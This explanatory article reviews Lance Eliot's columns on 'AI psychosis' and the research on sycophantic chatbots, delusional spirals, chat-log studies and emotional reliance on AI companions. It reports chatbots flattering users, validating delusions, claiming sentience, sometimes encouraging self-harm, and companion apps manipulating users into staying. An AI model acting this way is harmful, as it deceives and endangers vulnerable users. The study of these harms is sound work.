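# Lance Eliot on AI psychosis, delusions and unhealthy reliance on chatbots

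## Who Lance Eliot is and what he means by AI psychosis

Lance Eliot is an AI scientist and consultant who writes a long-running column on artificial intelligence for Forbes. Since 2025 he has written there repeatedly about people whose thinking becomes distorted through long conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. This is popularly called "AI psychosis", an informal label, not a recognised diagnosis, for delusions or a loss of contact with reality that arise or worsen with chatbot use. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Eliot usually calls the companies that develop these systems "AI makers", and much of his writing concerns what they and therapists owe to people who get into difficulty.

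His background is in technology and business. According to his author biography at the National Law Review, he was a professor at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI lab, and more recently an invited fellow at Stanford. He has also been a technology executive, a venture capitalist and a partner in a consulting firm, and he advises law firms on AI through his company, Techbrium. His Forbes column has had more than 8.1 million views, according to the biography. It lists no training in psychiatry or psychology, so Eliot is defining a mental condition from outside the professions that treat such conditions.

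Mental health has nonetheless become one of his main subjects. In his Forbes column of 22 January 2026, *Therapists Having To Clean Up The Human Mental Messes*, he says he has written well over a hundred pieces on AI and mental health and mentions an appearance on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. Eliot also has a newsletter, *AI For Mental Health*. Its posts from the first half of 2025 range from AI pep talks after a holiday to a clinical trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth. A March 2025 post, "Don't Let AI Overtake Your Mind", discusses generative AI as a habit or obsession.

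Eliot starts from the view that people already use chatbots for mental health advice on a mass scale. In *Therapists Must Be Superhuman When Competing With AI*, Eliot (2025) writes that people can ask any of the big general-purpose systems for guidance "freely and all day long". He also ranks mental health advice as the top use of these systems. His figures are imprecise. The column of 22 January gives ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users, while one from five days earlier gives it over 700 million, and both describe the share who raise mental health only as "a notable proportion". The premise can still hold, since one percent of the lower figure would be seven million people.

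Eliot sees benefits as well as risks in this use. In his 22 January column he describes a worldwide experiment with everyone as guinea pigs, but he also says that AI can be "a huge bolstering force for mental health". He treats AI psychosis as one bad outcome of a practice that he expects to continue and partly welcomes.

### Psychosis, delusion and a warning from 2023

Psychosis is a group of symptoms that can occur in several illnesses, including schizophrenia, delusional disorder and some forms of bipolar disorder. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, gives the standard account in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*. He lists four main kinds of symptom: delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing or seeing something that is not there), disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. Any one of these counts as psychotic.

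A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026) quotes the definition in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual that American clinicians use to make diagnoses, as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The important word is "fixed". Girgis explains that conviction comes in degrees, and that clinicians in his field rate unusual ideas on a scale from 0 to 6. A score of 1 or 2 is typical of ordinary people. From 3 to 5, the idea is a problem but the person can still doubt it. Only at 6, complete conviction, is it a delusion. On this strict reading, someone who is 99% sure that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission does not yet have a delusion.

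The idea that chatbots might push people along that scale is older than the label. In August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial on it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Dolan (2025) summarises the argument in *ChatGPT psychosis?*. A chatbot seems alive although the user knows it is a machine, and Østergaard suggested that the strain of holding both thoughts could set off psychosis in people already predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. He invented examples of what a clinician might meet, including a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes they have worked out a plan to save the planet with its help. There were no verified cases. Østergaard had tried the chatbots himself, and he describes the worry as a "gut feeling"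 in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

Then letters began to arrive from users and, more often, their relatives. Dolan reports that monthly views of the editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, and that Østergaard published a second editorial that August, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone had tested it. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts and mood change as they talk to a chatbot.

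Østergaard's hypothesis concerned only delusions in people prone to them. The phrase "AI psychosis", which caught on in 2025, has neither limit, and neither does Eliot's use of it.

### Eliot's definition

Eliot defines AI psychosis in *Topsy-Turvy Role Of AI Providing Therapy For Humans Experiencing AI Psychosis*, a Forbes column of 17 January 2026 that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC has reposted in full. He calls his definition a "strawman definition", a draft for others to improve or reject. He says that no fully accepted clinical definition exists and that deciding what counts as AI psychosis is "loosey-goosey" for now.

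Eliot defines AI psychosis as "an adverse mental condition" in which a person develops "distorted thoughts, beliefs, and potentially concomitant behaviors" as a result of conversation with AI. He says it often follows "prolonged and maladaptive discourse", and that the person typically has great difficulty telling what is real from what is not. One or more symptoms may indicate the condition, and they usually form "a collective connected set".

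The first element covers much more than psychosis. A depressed man who is sure that all his colleagues despise him has distorted thoughts, and therapists treat people like him every day without calling them psychotic. Eliot imagines a harder case in his Forbes column of 22 January, in which a chatbot tells a user that their symptoms suggest emotional neglect in childhood, and the user becomes convinced that this explains everything. Eliot presents the episode as something for a therapist to uncover and does not call it AI psychosis, even though the user has a distorted belief that came from a conversation with AI. Only the sentence about telling real from unreal could exclude this user from the definition, and Eliot softens that sentence with "typically".

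In Eliot's definition, changes in behaviour "potentially" accompany the beliefs, so they are not required. Clinicians treat disorganised behaviour as a psychotic symptom in its own right, with or without a strange belief behind it. Eliot does not mention hallucinations or disorganised speech in his definition. It includes thoughts that fall well short of delusion, which makes it broader than the clinical account, but it omits most of the recognised symptoms.

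Eliot's definition also specifies a cause, since the distortion must come about "as a result of conversational engagement with AI". Most medical labels for psychosis describe the patient's condition and leave the cause open, because it is usually hard to establish. To apply Eliot's test strictly, a therapist would have to know how the client would have fared without the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose instead that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with features of the chatbot, and they call even this mechanism provisional. Girgis gives the chatbot a still smaller role. He told the National Academy of Medicine that, in the cases that draw the most attention, it strengthens an unusual idea the person already had.

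Prolonged use has better support. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, lists conversations of thousands of messages among the risk factors that recur in public reports of harm. He adds the belief that the chatbot is sentient and, more tentatively, talking to it by voice. The term "maladaptive" is less helpful because people can tell that use was maladaptive mostly from its bad result.

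A psychiatrist would immediately recognise difficulty in telling real from unreal, and with a firmer verb that symptom could have defined the condition on its own. The "connected set" of symptoms is of little use to a clinician because Eliot does not list them, say how long they must last or explain how to rule out an ordinary psychotic illness in someone who happens to use ChatGPT.

Eliot's loose definition is good enough for a wife who wonders whether to worry about her husband's nights with a chatbot, because a false alarm would lead only to an awkward conversation. It is too loose for counting cases. The American Psychological Association had a similar problem in a June 2026 survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, in which 15% said that patients were developing "distorted thinking or delusions" after engaging with chatbots. That answer covers both a depressed man's gloomy certainties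 and the conviction of being the Messiah, so it can't be used to work out how many patients were psychotic. Eliot himself seems to want a narrower category, since he writes in the same column of "AI psychosis and other AI-induced mental health issues", but his definition doesn't show how to tell AI psychosis from the other issues.

### The dispute over the name

The simplest objection to the label is that it has no official standing. Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychologist, said in a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual", though she thought it described a real and "pretty concerning emerging pattern". Absence from the DSM-5 is by itself weak evidence against the label, because the manual came out in 2013, nine years before ChatGPT. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association raised a stronger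 objection in the same article, that there was little evidence beyond "a lot of anecdotal stories".

Other sceptics think the label renames illnesses that already have names. Psychiatrists told TIME that the cases seemed to show familiar vulnerabilities in a new setting. Girgis partly agrees. He thinks the phenomenon has grown but is not new in kind, because articles and videos were confirming his patients' odd ideas years before they had chatbots. On the sceptics' view, a patient who becomes deluded while using ChatGPT has delusional disorder, mania or early schizophrenia, and the chatbot use is part of the case history rather than the diagnosis.

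A third complaint is that "psychosis" is too broad a word. The cases involve "predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis", according to TIME, so James MacCabe, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, would call the phenomenon "AI delusional disorder". The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) fits his description, since the patient had delusions and disturbed sleep but no hallucinations. Still, delusions alone are enough for psychosis on the standard account, so the popular term is imprecise rather than wrong. MacCabe's term also has a drawback, because "disorder" sounds like an entry in a diagnostic manual, and nobody has yet shown that this is a distinct illness.

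The journal article *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (2025) uses the term AI psychosis "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" and proposes no new syndrome. Others use wording that presents AI as the cause. Psychiatric News, the newspaper of the association that publishes the DSM-5, titled an October 2025 special report by Adrian Preda "AI-Induced Psychosis: A New Frontier in Mental Health".

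Eliot concedes the sceptics' main point when he calls the term loosey-goosey, but his advice stays the same. In his Forbes column of 17 January, he says that anyone genuinely undergoing AI psychosis should seek help directly from a human therapist. That is sensible, but it supports the label less than it may appear to, because a psychiatrist can already diagnose and treat a delusion under the existing headings. The better argument for a name is that it prompts people to ask about the chatbot. Girgis's first step in treatment is to reduce or end the patient's time with it, and a clinician who doesn't ask would miss that step.

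A small survey suggests that many specialists consider "AI psychosis" both misleading and concerning. The Society of Digital Psychiatry polled its members in January and February 2026 and received 97 submissions. The tables in JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* cover 95 of them. Asked how they saw the "AI psychosis" phenomenon, 58 of the 94 who answered (about 62%) chose "misleading, but concerning", 19 chose "concerning, full-stop", 8 thought it overblown, and 9 wrote their own answer. In total, 77 chose one of the two "concerning" answers, although the group leaned towards optimism about AI in mental health. Of those surveyed, 38 expected more benefit than risk, while 16 were more worried about the risks.

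JMIR Publications, which ran the survey with the society, interprets the result as a rejection of AI psychosis as a diagnostic category. But the question did not ask about diagnosis, and members could find the term misleading for other reasons. In another headline finding, 31 of 93 members said they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. The published results, however, describe these 31 as having come across someone who uses AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague, which is far more ordinary. Fewer than a hundred members replied, so the survey is a fair indication of opinion among people who follow the subject, but it can't reliably show how often delusions occur.

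By September 2026, the American Psychological Association had settled on a compromise in its own magazine. *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the popular term in quotation marks, and the line below the title refers to "AI-induced psychological harm" and says psychologists are pressing for safeguards. The substitute phrase drops the claim about psychosis but keeps the claim that AI is the cause, which is the less certain of the two.

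Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients when the news stories began, but it never came. He objects that any case involving a chatbot now gets the label, which makes it harder to notice the people who may really have AI-induced psychosis. With two co-authors, he has proposed in *The Lancet* that clinicians instead ask what part the chatbot played. It may have been the catalyst of symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, the amplifier of an existing illness, the co-author of a story that grew over time and urged the user towards risky acts, or merely the object of the delusion, as when a patient developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Eliot's definition, read strictly, describes the catalyst, which Torous believes is very rare.

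## How a chatbot and its user build up a false belief together

Of the roles Torous describes, the co-author comes closest to Eliot's view. In his Forbes column of 17 January 2026, Eliot writes of "the co-creation of delusions via human-AI collaboration", and in another five days later he warns that AI may be "insidiously helping users in co-creating delusions that can lead to self-harm". The term implies that the user and the chatbot build up the delusion together, each turn adding to the last, rather than the user arriving with a finished delusion or the chatbot simply implanting one.

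Eliot says less about how this happens. In his 17 January column he points to personalisation, writing that the AI has adapted its chats "to the whims of the person" and that this "somehow triggered" the condition. He doesn't mention sycophancy in either column. Many researchers see sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, as the main driver. It fits Eliot's description fairly well, since a chatbot that adapts to someone's whims will mostly agree with them, but the detailed explanation comes from other people.

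Dohnány and colleagues published one such explanation in *Nature Mental Health* in 2026. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a loop in which the user brings up a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, and the user grows more convinced and returns to the idea, which becomes more elaborate with each round. Dohnány and colleagues compare this loop to *folie à deux*, the old psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely attached people come to share. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, goes further and treats the delusion as "distributed", meaning that the thinking behind it takes place across the person and the chatbot.

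### Why chatbots flatter

An LLM's tendency to flatter comes mostly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage that follows learning to predict the next word in a huge body of text. People rate or compare alternative replies to the same message. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the LLM so that its replies score higher. If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the second model gives agreement a slightly higher score, and over many rounds of adjustment the LLM learns to agree more. According to PsyPost, Østergaard makes the same link in his second editorial, saying that training that rewards answers people are happy with can lead a model to mirror a user's beliefs, even delusional ones.

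A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without anyone intending it. The Straits Times commentary *Some chatbots tell you what you want to hear* (2025) calls this "sycophancy by design", arguing that users who feel affirmed become attached and keep paying their subscriptions. That commercial incentive is real, but a charity that trained its chatbot on the same ratings would get flattery too.

An LLM produces each reply by continuing all the text so far. Suppose a user writes that the number plates on her street contain messages for her and asks what today's mean. Her question assumes that the messages exist, so a reply that offers a meaning follows more smoothly than one that disputes the assumption. That reply becomes part of the text the LLM continues next time. After fifty such turns, the conversation contains a detailed code, much of it produced by the chatbot.

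OpenAI accidentally demonstrated the training problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon reported absurd praise. According to Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us*, the chatbot called one user's plan to sell excrement on a stick "not just smart — it's genius". More worryingly, Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) describes users who said they had stopped taking their medication and received answers such as "I am so proud of you." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model "glazes too much", and the company withdrew the update within days.

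In a follow-up post in May, OpenAI admitted that such behaviour could raise concerns about users' mental health. It explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the other test results looked good. This is unusually direct evidence for the account of training above, since the developer changed what it rewarded and the flattery increased. Withdrawing the update did not end the problem, and two weeks later Futurism saw little evidence of a real fix.

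According to Fortune (2026), a study published in *Science* in March 2026 tested 11 leading AI systems and found that all of them were sycophantic to some degree. The systems affirmed users about 49% more often than humans did, a figure that the clinical psychologist Dr. Prerna Kohli (2026) also cites. This is a relative difference, so if people backed the user in 40 cases out of 100, the chatbots would do so in about 60. One of the researchers, Myra Cheng of Stanford, told Fortune that the idea for the study came from seeing people around her misled by relationship advice that "tends to take your side, no matter what".

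Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with about 2,400 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. Training chatbots on such ratings would therefore favor sycophantic answers. Overconfidence after a quarrel is much less serious than psychosis, but the experiments show that a chatbot's agreement can make ordinary people more certain that they are right.

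### The case of Ms. A

In *“You’re Not Crazy”*, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco describe a patient, Ms. A, whose chatbot agreed with her in this way as she developed psychosis (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). She was 26 and had never been psychotic or manic before she came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had recently slept too little, and was spending long periods absorbed in chatbot conversations. Stimulants and lack of sleep can both contribute to psychosis even without chatbot use.

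Her doctors had her chat logs, so they did not have to rely on her memory of the conversations. The chatbot had validated and encouraged the belief about her brother. It also told her "you're not crazy", the words that became the article's title. This ordinary reassurance may have removed a doubt that was still protecting Ms. A.

She went into hospital agitated and took antipsychotic medication, and her delusions went away. They came back three months later. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she was still using chatbots heavily. She went back into hospital briefly.

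The relapse is a poor test of the chatbot's role because, by Pierre and colleagues' account, the chatbot use continued while both medicines changed. The medicine changes could explain the relapse at least as well. The researchers are suitably careful in concluding that new delusions can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, and they name three possible warning signs: the chatbot's sycophancy, the user's immersion, and "deification", or treating the chatbot as something like a god.

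### What the chat logs show

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. In about half of them, the user developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and in about half, the conversation turned to whether the AI was sentient. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

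The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes to describe the content of messages, such as "the user endorses a delusion" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then had Gemini, Google's LLM, read every message with the three before it and score how well each code fitted. To check the results, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves. Gemini's labels matched the majority human label 77.9% of the time, which is good enough for identifying broad patterns but not for judging a single message.

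The chatbots claimed or implied feelings or sentience in 21.2% of their messages, and in 37.5% they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. Moore and colleagues put the overall share of sycophantic messages at more than 80% in one passage and more than 70% in another. Both figures need some care, because one of the most common codes in the category is the reflective summary, in which the chatbot restates what the user has said to signal understanding, as therapists routinely do. The claims of grand significance are better evidence that the chatbot and user build a belief together. When one user mused in passing that an AI's inability to feel stillness might be a bar to sentience, the chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

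Eliot warns about self-harm, and users in the logs expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide.

Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people's chatbot logs to find out who was influencing whom. By their count, the chatbots sent 59,822 messages endorsing a delusion and the users sent 27,677. Even allowing for mislabelled messages, this twofold difference means the chatbots were doing more than repeating their users' beliefs.

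In their statistical model, each delusional message gives a push that makes further delusional messages more likely, and the push fades from turn to turn. There are four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages. For a message by the user, the model can be written as

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is that of the user's own. Each z jumps when a delusional message comes from that source, then decays at its own rate. Each β is the weight given to the corresponding z. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

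Mehta and colleagues fitted this model, then fitted it again without the path from chatbot to user. The reduced version represents the view that users drive their own delusions and chatbots merely repeat them. It predicted the users' messages much less well. The test statistic for the difference was 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level. The full model gave these estimates:

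| Path of influence | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated push, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect is almost gone within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user starts out much weaker but fades more slowly, so it is the larger one after about two turns. New messages also arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded, and these effects add up. The chatbot's influence on the user tends to stay raised for about nine of the user's messages, while the user's influence on the chatbot stays raised for about four of the chatbot's replies.

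The chatbot's influence on itself has the largest cumulative effect. On average it roughly triples the odds that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion, and the odds stay raised for about 17 of the chatbot's messages. This is hard to explain by sycophancy alone, because a chatbot that only flattered would drop the delusion as soon as the user did, and these chatbots tended to carry on with what they had already said. Mehta and colleagues therefore argue that safety tests should check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply as well as whether it avoids giving one. They say most existing tests simulate a delusion-prone user and assess only the response.

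The two-way model's result is weaker evidence of causation than its huge test statistic suggests. It shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Something outside the log, such as lack of sleep, could be influencing both the user's messages and the chatbot's. The labelling may also exaggerate the link, because the LLM that labelled each message also saw the three before it. It might have labelled a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional only because of what the chatbot had just said. An experiment would settle the question, but Mehta and colleagues rule out deliberately drawing people into delusions as unethical.

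The studies also cannot show how often chatbot use ends in delusion, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of it. There is no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and those users may have received just as much flattery. The researchers had no diagnoses for most participants, so they cannot say who was already vulnerable. The second study is not an independent check on the first, because both draw on the same pool of donated logs. Most of the conversations with an identifiable model involved GPT-4o, the model with the troubled update, although Moore and colleagues found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations too.

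### Cause or amplifier?

It remains unclear whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional or only strengthens something already there. Girgis takes the second view, which has some historical support. People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions, from radios to satellites, and few psychiatrists would say the technology made them delusional.

Vulnerable people may also seek out chatbots. In a survey for the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, people more prone to delusional ideas were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that those around them had dismissed (a moderate correlation of 0.37). If the people most at risk of psychosis also use chatbots the most, psychosis and heavy chatbot use will be correlated even where the chatbot doesn't contribute to the psychosis.

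Cases in patients with no psychiatric history don't refute this view, because every psychotic illness has a first episode. If one adult in 10,000 has a first episode in a given year, 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would have one that year even if chatbots had no effect. A few dozen striking stories therefore prove little, and the absence of a wave of patients, which Torous describes, counts against any large effect.

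Those who think chatbots can cause delusions reply that a radio doesn't answer back. The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak told the Pulitzer Center that "for the first time the delusions are now happening with the machines". The Pulitzer Center also describes the case of Jim, a user of the chatbot Grok who had never had psychosis or mania before his conversations with it. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the psychiatric researcher Hamilton Morrin similarly argues that a chatbot converses, seems to show empathy and reinforces even outlandish beliefs, creating a feedback loop that may sustain delusions in a way older technology could not.

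*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, also offers some theoretical support. It models a perfectly rational user who updates beliefs by the laws of probability. Suppose this user thinks an idea has a 10% chance of being true, and treats each supportive reply as twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. After six supportive replies, the user thinks the chance is 88%. According to Blaze Media, the model's users still spiralled when the researchers warned them about the sycophancy, which gave them reason to discount the praise. They also spiralled when the researchers stopped the chatbot from stating falsehoods, because a chatbot can mislead by selecting only the true statements that suit the user. The model shows that even a perfectly rational person can spiral, but not how often this happens to real people,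 who also talk to friends and lose interest.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". McGill University quotes this line in connection with today's chatbots, but it is less useful here than it seems, because Weizenbaum was writing about users who were not psychotic but mistakenly felt that a simple program understood them.

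The evidence fits amplification better, provided that "vulnerable" includes people without a psychiatric diagnosis. Odd ideas are common, and Mehta and colleagues point out that clinically serious delusions differ from them in preoccupation and distress as well as conviction. A chatbot that moves someone from 2 to 6 on Girgis's scale has both amplified an existing idea and helped cause an illness. Ms. A's risk factors were a common prescription and too little sleep, which millions of people share at some point. The argument becomes circular if anyone who becomes delusional is assumed to have been vulnerable all along, because no case could then count against the amplifier view. Researchers could avoid this by measuring people's proneness to delusions before they become heavy users and following them over time.

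Eliot's wording puts him closer to those who see the chatbot as a cause. In the 17 January column, he places AI "at the root of AI psychosis" and writes of "AI-induced" conditions. He also says "not everyone falls into a mental abyss when using AI", and on 22 January he writes that AI guidance harms "not everyone, just some". He doesn't explain in either column what sets the people who are harmed apart, or discuss whether they were vulnerable beforehand.

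## Emotional reliance on chatbots and AI companions

Emotional reliance is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that harms a person's relationships, duties or wellbeing. It can develop without the person believing anything false about the chatbot. Eliot raised a similar problem in his newsletter post of 9 March 2025, "Don't Let AI Overtake Your Mind", which he sums up as "Generative AI can be a habit or obsession for some people".

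The line is cautious, saying only that this can happen to some people. It also groups habit with obsession, which a user would want to tell apart. Asking a chatbot for a recipe every evening is a habit, while being unable to settle until it has said goodnight is closer to an obsession. Eliot's summary doesn't say when one becomes the other. Its only advice is in the title, which leaves the remedy to the user's self-control. He was hardly telling people to give up chatbots, since another post from the same day presents AI as a help in learning to be frugal.

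### Heavy use and harmful use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a 2025 paper on a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately. They defined emotional dependence as how far people felt distress when separated from the chatbot and felt that they needed it, and problematic use as excessive and compulsive use that damages physical, mental or social wellbeing. Using a chatbot for long hours does not by itself meet either definition. A translator who works with ChatGPT all day but doesn't think about it after work would score low on both scales, while someone who talks to it for twenty minutes a night and panics when the service goes down could score high on dependence.

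Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which the most involved players were doing better than lonely people who played more casually. Similarly, the American Psychiatric Association's *Taking a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots* says that the quality of social media use probably matters more than the time spent on it, and suggests that the same is true of chatbots.

What someone uses a chatbot for can matter a good deal. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) gives the example of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who ask chatbots for reassurance. The answer calms them for a while but often strengthens the need to ask again. Unlike a friend, who would eventually tire of the question, a chatbot will answer it at any hour, as often as they ask.

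Zak Stein, quoted by the Center for Humane Technology, thinks this everyday dependence is a bigger problem than psychosis. He considers the label "AI psychosis" inadequate because it draws attention to the most extreme cases and away from the many people who quietly come to depend on AI companions (chatbots designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant). Even Eliot's broad definition leaves these people out, because a lonely man who prefers his chatbot's company to his brother's may have no distorted thoughts.

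### Why people become attached

A chatbot's simplest attraction is that it is always available. Cheong, Chen and colleagues note in *Emotional Reliance on AI* that people form bonds with systems that are constantly available and don't judge them, and confide things that leave them vulnerable. Eliot has also noted this availability, but when discussing mental health advice rather than companionship.

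Memory adds to the attachment. An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves notes about the user and adds them to the text the model processes before it replies. The user then doesn't have to explain again who her sister is or why she dreads Sundays. Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that feeling understood without having to explain deepens dependence, and reports that Altman now considers better memory a more important advance than better reasoning. Memory also makes it harder to switch to a rival chatbot, which would have to learn everything from the beginning.

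Developers can give a chatbot a warm persona through training and standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Fang and colleagues used such instructions to create two voice versions of ChatGPT, one professional and one more expressive and responsive. People assigned to the expressive voice talked to it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the professional voice and 4.35 for text. Speaking instead of typing accounts for more of the increase from text to the expressive voice than warmth does.

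KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* also points out that users don't have to give a chatbot anything in return. Eisikovits and Turner see a danger in this lack of friction in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*. Human relationships involve boredom and disagreement, so someone who gets used to a chatbot's sycophancy may learn the wrong habits for dealing with people.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used manipulative replies when users said goodbye. Some replies appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out, and others described physically holding the user back. These tactics made people stay longer. They are a problem for any advice that relies on self-control, including the advice in Eliot's title, because the app pressures users to stay just as they decide to stop.

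Many people who end up with an AI companion didn't set out to find one. Vera, a 44-year-old woman from Massachusetts, began using AI in 2023 for small jobs such as counting the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised version of the chatbot Claude had declared their love for each other. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*. "It just kind of happened." *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) similarly questions the common assumption that people deliberately turn to AI for emotional support.

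The clearest public sign of such attachment came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Eisikovits and Turner, many subscribers had grown attached to the older model's warm, eagerly agreeable tone, and their complaints forced Altman to admit that the company had botched the launch. OpenAI then restored their access to the old model.

The protest shows that people can become attached to a general-purpose product that wasn't marketed as a friend. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a novelist who just preferred GPT-4o's prose also had reason to complain, and people can miss something without having depended on it. For users who were dependent, removing the model caused distress, and OpenAI could relieve it only by restoring the model and letting the dependence continue. Users of dedicated companion apps face the same kind of loss. According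 to Scientific American, one man told a researcher about his vanished companion, "I hope she can come back". The magazine puts downloads of products such as Xiaoice and Replika at more than half a billion.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, the professional voice or the expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. A third of the conditions let people choose their own topics. The others gave them a daily prompt, which was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped technology.

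On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change is strong evidence that chatbots had an effect, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative, although the differences were small. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with longer daily use. Personal conversations left people a little lonelier than freely chosen ones but less dependent. Among the heaviest users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence. This counts somewhat against the idea that dependence grows mainly out of intimate talk, and it fits Vera's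 account of how her dependence began.

Time spent talking to the chatbot had the most consistent link with bad outcomes. People who talked to it longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less and showed more problematic use. These links held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, and the link with dependence was the largest.

The extra time may not have caused the damage, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week. He becomes lonelier, sees fewer of their shared friends and spends longer with ChatGPT. His results would look the same as if ChatGPT had made him lonely. Adjusting for his starting scores wouldn't help, because the break-up came afterwards. The same problem affects the comparison of voice with text at equal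 time. Voice made people talk longer, so someone who typed for ten minutes a day was probably keener on the chatbot than someone who spoke for ten. To measure the effect of time, researchers would have to assign it, for example by giving some users a daily limit.

The trial also included few people whose use might be described by Eliot's word "obsession". Participants averaged 5.32 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Those who had were more dependent at the end of the trial, which may mean they already had the habit when it began.

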